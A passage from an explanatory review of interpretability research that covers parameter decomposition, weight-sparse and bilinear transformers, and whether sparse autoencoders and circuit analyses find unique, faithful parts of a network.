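| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important very often | 0.0001 |
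| Leftover weights | Any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original matrix | 10,000,000 |

The frequency term is also new. Two unrelated mechanisms can share a rank-one matrix, and the importance term doesn't favor separating them, since its penalty is the same for one subcomponent needed 1,000 times as for two needed 500 times each. The frequency term penalizes a subcomponent needed $s$ times by roughly $s\log_2(1+s)$, so separating the mechanisms lowers the total penalty from about 9,970 to about 8,970.

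A perfect adversary would be too strict a test. In theories of superposition, idle circuits add small errors that cancel on average, like those of the 100 subcomponents above, but an adversary could always choose masks that make them add up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the adversary to use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it can exploit systematic faults but not chance errors in a single sentence.

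### A language model in 10,000 pieces

They applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. The decomposition covers all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers. It ended with about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 are needed per token.

How much of the model these 205 capture depends on the test. The original model's loss was 2.71. With every subcomponent on, the loss was 2.72, and with random masks it was 2.84. When only the subcomponents with some causal importance stayed on, it rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition also withstood only a weak adversary, since the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks but 25 after 160 steps. So not all the subcomponents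 marked as unimportant on an input are strictly unimportant.

The attention layers gave the most interesting results. Researchers usually take the attention head as the unit there, as in the account of induction heads. In the paper's interactive edition, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) use subcomponents that can extend over every head in a layer. Since an attention score multiplies a query by a key, the score in head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

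$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (\mathbf{v}_c\cdot x_i)\,\big(\mathbf{u}^h_c\cdot \mathbf{u}^h_{c'}\big)\,(\mathbf{v}_{c'}\cdot x_j),$$

leaving out an adjustment for the distance between the two tokens. The middle factor shows how strongly the pair interacts in that head.

One pair of query and key subcomponents in the second layer makes tokens attend to those just before them. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens. The pair has this effect in the layer's obvious previous-token head and in several others. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing almost any other query subcomponent made little difference. The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks to direct attention to the last such boundary, at a short distance in some heads and a long one in others.

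A third behaviour, which links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", is located mainly in two heads. The mechanism is crude, since a verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

These are good examples of parts that an inventory of heads would miss. But they come from one layer of one small model, and the researchers chose the behaviours.

### How large is a circuit?

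Braun and colleagues also traced whole predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. Six were enough when all the others were switched off. Four carry femaleness forward from "princess", and two respond to "lost" by raising the scores of pronouns. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

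But when an adversary could partly switch the other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce "her" but do not counteract the rest of the model, which makes other words more likely. Braun and colleagues suspect the same fault affects much of the earlier work that finds circuits by switching everything else off. Their search that allowed for the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. They did not try to explain all 150.

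### Editing without retraining

If a subcomponent is a step in the computation, changing it should change that step and little else. Braun and colleagues chose one that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector $\mathbf{u}$ with a multiple of the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. A rule that applied to every colon would not have worked, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

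The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers compared it with small low-rank adjustments (LoRAs) trained on the same matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the neighbouring words less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. Braun and colleagues describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that someone who understands a piece of the weights can sometimes rewrite it directly, but it does not show that this works better than ordinary training when examples are available.

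### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD subcomponents or transcoder features. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the model's loss less than transcoders did, by all three ways of counting the parts. That comparison favoured VPD because it is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained on the output of each layer. When the methods were trained on the same objectives, VPD's clear lead disappeared, although it did better on objectives it had not been trained on.

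VPD's stronger advantage is that it resists feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with many narrow ones. Giving VPD up to four times as many subcomponents did not increase the number it used, while the transcoders' features kept splitting. Subcomponents have to add up to a fixed matrix and work when the others are present, so a narrow duplicate interferes with the rest.

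VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. To test this, they gave a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

### Does it work on larger models?

VPD is demanding even on a 67-million-parameter model, which is tiny by 2026 standards. It uses a second transformer to predict causal importance, with a residual stream more than twice as wide as the studied model's. Applying VPD to a new model usually requires adjusting six settings, three of them extensively. VPD is less fragile than APD, which found the right answer only within a narrow range of settings, but it still needs a lot of tuning for a model whose true parts are unknown.

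The only outside test of VPD is discouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to a single matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. ASPD ties each weight component to a feature of the model's activations, and that feature determines when the component is on.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
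| Intruders found, VPD (chance is 0.20) | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruders found, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Precision of edits relative to random ones, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits relative to random ones, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's poor scores to its reliance on the model's final output, which provides little information about a matrix many layers earlier. They add that weights alone allow many decompositions and that activations supply the missing constraint. Since VPD already uses data to choose among decompositions, as in the identity-matrix example, the disagreement is over which data to use. Rivals may not have tuned VPD as well as its inventors would, but its scores stayed near chance on the two larger models even with the threshold Goodfire recommends.

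ASPD achieves its scores by not requiring the components to sum to the original matrix or to survive arbitrary removals. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework. ASPD's components can therefore be interpretable and useful for editing without being pieces of the original weights, though finding such pieces was the reason for decomposing weights.

### When do two pieces make one part?

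Rank-one subcomponents may be too small to be mechanisms. A mechanism that passes through an MLP needs at least one piece of the matrix that leads in and one of the matrix that leads out. Bushnaq and colleagues group the pieces using the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the shortest complete description. If there are $k$ groups, and group $i$ has $r_i$ pieces and is needed $s_i$ times, the cost is

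$$\sum_i s_i\big(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i\big).$$

The first term is the length of the code that names a group each time it is needed, and the second is the length of the description of its contents. Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes ten bits, and two single pieces are each needed 100 times. Keeping them separate gives a total description length of $200(10 + \alpha)$. If they are always needed together, merging them reduces the total to $100(10 + 2\alpha)$, which is shorter whatever the value of $\alpha$. If each is needed with the other only half the time, the merged group is needed 150 times and the total is $150(10 + 2\alpha)$, so merging shortens the description only when $\alpha$ is below 5.

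The researcher chooses $\alpha$, which sets how finely the network is divided. At zero, all the pieces merge back into the original network, and at very large values each piece stays separate. Description length therefore ranks groupings only after this choice has been made, which is one form of a wider problem of non-uniqueness. Braun and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and seldom used the groups, because single subcomponents could usually be understood on their own. Their grouping also considers only whether pieces are needed at the same token, so it could miss an induction head, whose query and key pieces may work at different positions.

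A deeper objection is that nothing in training rewards a network for being short to describe. The reply is that, besides seeking a short description, VPD requires its pieces to add up to the real weights and survive removal tests. That is a stronger safeguard than SAEs have, but it weakens as the adversary improves. Braun and colleagues also concede that they want a short description of the computation, but VPD minimises the description of the weights involved in it.

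The difference lies in the nonlinear steps. Each subcomponent has about the simplest formula possible, which multiplies a fixed vector by a number read from the input. But subcomponents interact through neurons, and VPD does not decompose the neurons' nonlinear functions. The graphs in the princess example record how strongly one subcomponent affected another on that prompt, but not the rule that produced the effect. Early measurements suggest that these interactions are simpler than they might have been, which Braun and colleagues call encouraging but "far from definitive evidence".

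## Can networks be trained or designed to have simple parts?

Parameter decomposition, like SAEs and transcoders, looks for simple parts in a network whose training did little to encourage them. The alternative is to change the training or the architecture so that the parts come out simple. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark made an early attempt in 2023 with brain-inspired modular training. They gave each neuron a position in space and added a penalty to the loss,

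$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects them. Long connections cost more than short ones, so networks trained on small tasks kept few connections and fell into modules that were visible in a diagram. More recent work imposes stricter limits, either by forcing nearly all the weights to zero or by removing the nonlinearity that makes MLP layers hard to analyse.

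### Training with almost every weight at zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 weights was nonzero. A dense network has enough weights to spread a concept over many neurons, but in a sparse network this uses up weights needed elsewhere.

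The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In their circuits, a node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep, balancing the number of nodes against the loss. It froze every deleted node at its average activation. The target loss was 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

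### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP layer has a neuron that is positive on both kinds of opening mark (the detector) and another that is positive on double marks and negative on single ones (the classifier).
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is practically constant.
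3. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies its type to the end of the string.
4. A positive result raises the score of the double mark, and a negative one raises the score of the single mark.

If $d_j$ and $c_j$ are the detector and classifier at position $j$, and $q$ is the constant query, the head computes

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q d_j} c_j}{\sum_j e^{q d_j}}.$$

Suppose $q d_j$ is 6 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, and the classifier is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then gets about 95% of the attention, so the output is about 0.95 for a double mark and −0.95 for a single one.

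This circuit is one of the best candidates for a set of atoms in any language model. Each part has a short formula, and the parts combine through a handful of weights. The model also depends on its circuits, since its performance on the tasks collapsed when Gao and colleagues removed them and left everything else in place. But the two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so the formulas describe only what they do on this task.

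### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This is a poor way to count brackets because the average also depends on the number of tokens. In a simplified version, after ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets gives 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1. After 20 tokens, the nested list also gives 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

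Gao and colleagues confirmed that the unpruned model fails on long nested lists in this way. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These results are stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than a good score on the original task, because the researchers predicted them from the mechanism, and a wrong account of it would probably have made wrong predictions.

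The circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They could explain only part of how the third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

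### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in a dense model with the same training loss. This comparison counts edges, which favours sparse models because any group of nodes has fewer connections in a sparse network. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but results on the third were mixed.

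Making a model sparser without changing its size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Gao and colleagues found that they could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by widening the model without adding nonzero weights, because those weights can then go in more places. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros waste most of that capacity. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the hardware for dense multiplication performs about 989 trillion operations a second, while the hardware for everything else performs about 60 trillion. The researchers therefore think that sparse training is unlikely ever to produce a leading model. In a later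 post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a special model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

Limiting activations instead of weights may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only the eight most active could fire on any token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons and used them to predict when each would fire. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Across 35 models, the researchers estimated that a layer needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons falls from 64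 to 8. But even the largest of these models is tiny, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

A model whose neurons are known to be meaningful also gives researchers a way to check other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer of such a model and compared the directions each learned with the directions the neurons write. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, even though the layer's output is the kind of sparse sum that an SAE assumes.

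### When pruning invents a circuit

Drori also found that the pruning method can produce circuits that don't match what the sparse model does. He used it to search for a circuit that continued "when leo went to the woods" with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". Nothing in the model's training would have taught it this nonsensical task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

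In other cases, nodes changed their function. For example, one node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two names always had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits predicted whichever pronoun was opposite in gender to the second name. They failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the original model was right on 81% of those sentences.

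Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. He set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, and he now thinks averages might have been more faithful. But circuits made with averages had around 100 nodes, even for the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name. The published circuits may therefore be simple partly because the search selected for small size and good scores. This criticism applies less to the circuits for quotation marks and brackets, because Gao and colleagues also tested their explanations of those circuits on the complete model.

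Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one nonzero MLP weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight mattered. For a rule to pass on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%.

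| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, and sparsity clearly helps there. But most of the surviving weights have no reliable short rule for when they matter, and the rules that do exist don't describe what a weight contributes.

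### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

Bilinear layers have simple algebra by design and can keep all their weights. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues studied MLP layers that compute

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This is the SwiGLU layer used in most modern language models without its SiLU function. Each hidden unit is now a product of two weighted sums, $(w^\top x)(v^\top x)$. Any output of the layer adds up such products, so it can be written as $x^\top Q x$ for some symmetric matrix $Q$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which gives

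$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i^\top x)^2.$$

The output is a sum of squares that don't interact. This formula is exact for every input and can be computed from the weights alone. A ReLU layer has no equivalent formula, because which neurons are active depends on the input.

The simplest case is a unit that multiplies two inputs. Its matrix has ½ in the two off-diagonal places and zeros on the diagonal. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so

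$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

If the inputs are 0 or 1, this computes AND. With one input on, the difference of squares is ¼ − ¼ = 0, and with both on, it is 1 − 0 = 1.

### What the eigenvectors show

Pearce and colleagues trained a small network with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a few eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors for the digit 5, when projected back onto the pixels, looked like detectors for its top stroke and lower curve. In a network trained on pictures of clothes, the top eigenvectors picked out edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

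The eigenvectors also revealed a fault when the network was trained without regularisation. Some eigenvectors gave large weights to pixels at the edge of the image, which are nearly always blank. The researchers could make the network misread digits by changing only those pixels.

They also tried a puzzle from an earlier interpretability challenge, in which a hidden rule labelled an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. A bilinear network trained on the task had one dominant eigenvector, which looked like the target. The negative counts too because an image's match with the eigenvector is squared, so a strong match and a strong mismatch both give a large positive number. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

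In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit for negation. One output feature needs two inputs at once, a negation such as "not" and a feature that promotes negative words, which together shift the prediction towards positive words such as "good". The two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, nearly equal and opposite, as in the formula for $x_1x_2$. Those two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's strength, or 0.76 counting only the cases where it was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, but across this model and two larger ones, with 12 and 16 layers, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only the cases where the feature was active.

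This success depends partly on SAEs, which learn from data. In a shallow digit classifier, the interesting outputs are the digits, but in the middle of a language model someone has to choose which outputs to analyse, and Pearce and colleagues took theirs from SAEs. An eigenvector also may not have a single meaning, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular and the concepts a network uses may not be. Depth is a further problem, because two bilinear layers in a row produce terms of degree four and three produce terms of degree eight.

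Bilinear layers require much less extra training than sparse weights. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched the loss of SwiGLU layers for the same training time. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that language models with 500 million parameters needed about 4% more data to match the usual design, with an estimated range from 15% worse to 10% better. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes a way to compare bilinear networks from their weights alone. Across 101 snapshots of a two-layer language model in training, this method showed sharp transitions between stages that other measures blurred.

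But according to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed models still use gated layers such as SwiGLU, so researchers have to train a bilinear model from scratch. An earlier workshop paper, *Weight-Based Decomposition* (Pearce and colleagues, 2024), reports that further training converted the ordinary model TinyLlama-1.1B into a bilinear one, which may offer a shortcut. However, that training could also change the mechanisms researchers wanted to study.

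### Do ordinary networks contain the same circuits?

Finding readable circuits in a sparse network does not show that an ordinary network of equal ability has them too. Two networks can have the same average loss but work differently, and sparse training is designed to change which solutions a network learns. In modular addition, weight decay alone determined whether a network learned an algorithm or memorised the answers.

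The bracket experiment is the best evidence for a shared mechanism. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as expected if they too averaged over the text. But other mechanisms could also get worse with length, so the result is stronger evidence for a similar method of counting than for an identical circuit.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models with bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of linear maps before each attention or MLP layer to translate activations between them. The map into the sparse model also keeps only the largest values. The training objective favoured matching the dense model's predictions, even when the computation began in one model and finished in the other.

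The researchers then changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark and uses it, but not that it works out the type with two neurons and copies it with one head, as the sparse model does. The bridges match the models' activations between layers, and a dense layer could produce the same activations through a much messier computation.

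Korznikov and colleagues showed how messy that route could be by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers of 8,192. The dense layer's error was about 8%. Each of its neurons drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and one mixed body parts with expressions of time. Two networks can therefore compute nearly the same function, one with readable neurons and the other with tangled ones, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But the researchers trained this dense layer to copy a sparse one, and a layer trained directly on text may not be a compressed copy of anything simpler. Such a layer may also need less untangling, since Arora and colleagues found fairly small circuits among the neurons of an ordinary model.

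A more direct approach starts from the ordinary model's weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between them connects to only a few inputs and outputs. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of active weights. The whole process used less than 1% as much text as training that model from scratch.

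This makes it more plausible that ordinary weights have a sparse description, at least approximately. However, the extra training changes the network somewhat, and sparse connections are not necessarily meaningful. Yan and colleagues found that their units interact through the MLP's nonlinearity, and they caution against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning.

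## Is there only one correct way to divide a network into parts?

An ordinary network's weights may have one sparse description or many. If a network's parts are atoms, two researchers who study it carefully should find the same parts, as two chemists who analyse the same salt should find the same elements. Current methods mostly don't produce this agreement.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

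Leask and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a unique and complete list of atomic features. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

In a procedure called stitching, researchers copied features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the layer, it had added information the dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it overlapped with existing features, and the dictionary was counting the same information twice. Of the 1,536 features in one larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstruction was unusually poor on text containing that phrase.

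Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but larger ones tend to merge separate features into one. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction of length one, all at right angles. In a dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, a blue square activates two features with strength 1 each, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. In a dictionary with nine features, one for each coloured shape, it activates only the "blue square" feature, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the layer perfectly, so the sparsity penalty pushes training towards the one with nine.

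Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four pieces from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model chose the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The pieces also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

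The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the "Einstein" feature may contain something its pieces leave out, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even so, many features of the large dictionary are at least partly compounds, and no dictionary size gave a complete list in which every feature was indivisible.

A larger dictionary can also change the features it shares with a smaller one. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature for words that start with L. In a larger dictionary, that feature may split into narrower ones, such as one for names and one for ordinary words. Or it may survive but stop responding to "lion", because the larger dictionary has a "lion" feature whose direction already includes the first letter. Researchers call the second outcome absorption. Someone studying the general feature would conclude that the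 network treats "lion" as an exception, when the exception comes from the sparsity penalty.

### Two runs of the same method

Researchers at least choose dictionary size knowingly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights. They paired the features of two trained dictionaries to maximize average similarity, once by comparing the directions the features read and once by comparing the directions they write. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

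By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Runs may differ partly because a network has a very long list of true features and each run finds a different sample of them. Many of the unshared features did make sense on their own. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. But if sampling were the whole explanation, further runs should gradually turn up a match for every feature. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of features still appeared in only one, and that share seemed to be levelling off above zero.

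The instability depends partly on the dictionary's design. Dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features active agreed less than older ones with the simple sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported more than 90% agreement for the older design, using smaller dictionaries. Longer training raised the agreement, while larger dictionaries lowered it, so some of the disagreement may be an engineering problem. Paulo and Belrose nevertheless conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a list of the features a model really uses.

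### Features of an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that make sense are likely to be real by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe a sample of 100 features from each SAE, then scored how well the descriptions identified the words that activated each feature.

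In the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the method itself can't account for all the high scores. A more likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are rare, and a random network preserves much of that structure.

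However, features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The experiment shows that a good description of a feature can't establish that training produced it, but given these differences, it doesn't show that the features of trained networks are illusions. Méloux and colleagues, who drew the comparison with the dead salmon, propose that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates and report their uncertainty.

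### Thousands of explanations for one small network

SAEs might be a poor method. A stricter test is to list every possible explanation of a network and count how many pass, which is feasible only for tiny networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR.

In one search, the researchers looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, then for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 readings each. In another search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and swapped activations between inputs to find groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

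It is easy to see how one neuron can have two readings. Take a network whose inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, with two neurons in its first layer:

$$s = \max(0,\; a+b), \qquad r = \max(0,\; 2-a-b).$$

Two more neurons form the second layer, and the output is

$$1 - \tfrac12\max(0,\; s-r) - \tfrac12\max(0,\; r-s).$$

The neuron $s$ has three possible values but a logic gate has two, so reading $s$ as a gate requires a cutoff. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes $s$ mean "at least one input is on", and one between 1 and 2 makes it mean "both are on". The neuron $r$ has two readings for the same reason.

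| Inputs on | $s$ | $r$ | First reading: "at least one", "not both" | Second reading: "both", "neither" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | no, yes | no, yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes, yes | no, no | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | yes, no | yes, no | 0 |

On the first reading, the output is 1 when both statements are true, and on the second, it is 1 when both are false. Each reading is consistent on every input.

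An intervention can sometimes distinguish between the two readings. If a researcher copies $s = 2$ from an input with both on into a run with both off, then $s = r = 2$ and the output is 1. Only the first reading predicts this. Yet the second search by Méloux and colleagues relied on interventions of this kind, and many explanations still passed.

Several circuits can pass because networks contain spare parts. If two neurons do roughly the same job, deleting either one leaves a circuit that works, and the test doesn't ask whether the full network relied on the deleted one. The number of explanations grew quickly with the number of neurons per layer in networks trained on various logic gates:

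| Search | Median explanations, 2 neurons per layer | Median explanations, 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in slightly different neurons. Stricter tests would also reject many of the circuits. Parameter decomposition, for instance, requires an explanation to keep working when the supposedly irrelevant pieces are partly switched on.

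Computing logic gates on two inputs is also a very simple task for a network. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell to about four. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

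### Matching any network to any algorithm

The second search is a simple version of causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and assigns each variable a block of numbers inside the network. These blocks matter because even agreement between the network and the algorithm under every intervention may not show where each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

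The numbers need not be individual neurons. An alignment map $\phi$, which must be reversible, first rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copies the block $B$ from one to the other:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h_{\text{source}})]_B,\; [\phi(h_{\text{base}})]_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The network continues from $h'$, and its answer should match the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. In the base input, both pairs are matched, so the answer is yes. In the source input, the left pair is mismatched. Swapping in the source input's value of the variable "left pair matches" should change the answer to no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give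 the same answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test cannot distinguish between algorithms if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, because some $\phi$ perfectly matches any proposed algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof needs a few further assumptions, chiefly that every input produces a different activation vector in each layer, that each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

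The map succeeds because it does the algorithm's computation itself. Each input has its own activation vector, so $\phi$ can in effect identify the input from that vector and calculate the algorithm's variables. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can calculate the algorithm's answer from the new combination of values and return an activation vector that makes the network give that answer. The network encodes the input and converts the returned vector into an output.

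The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With flexible maps, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task. Training did not always find a map. An algorithm for the matching task that copied the first object stayed at around 50%, which the researchers attribute to maps that were not powerful enough.

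Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were almost perfect from the start. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, which is something researchers want to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but that no pretrained language model was then known to store a causal variable like this. Linear maps also occasionally scored higher than the network on its own task, so even they may compute part of the answer themselves.

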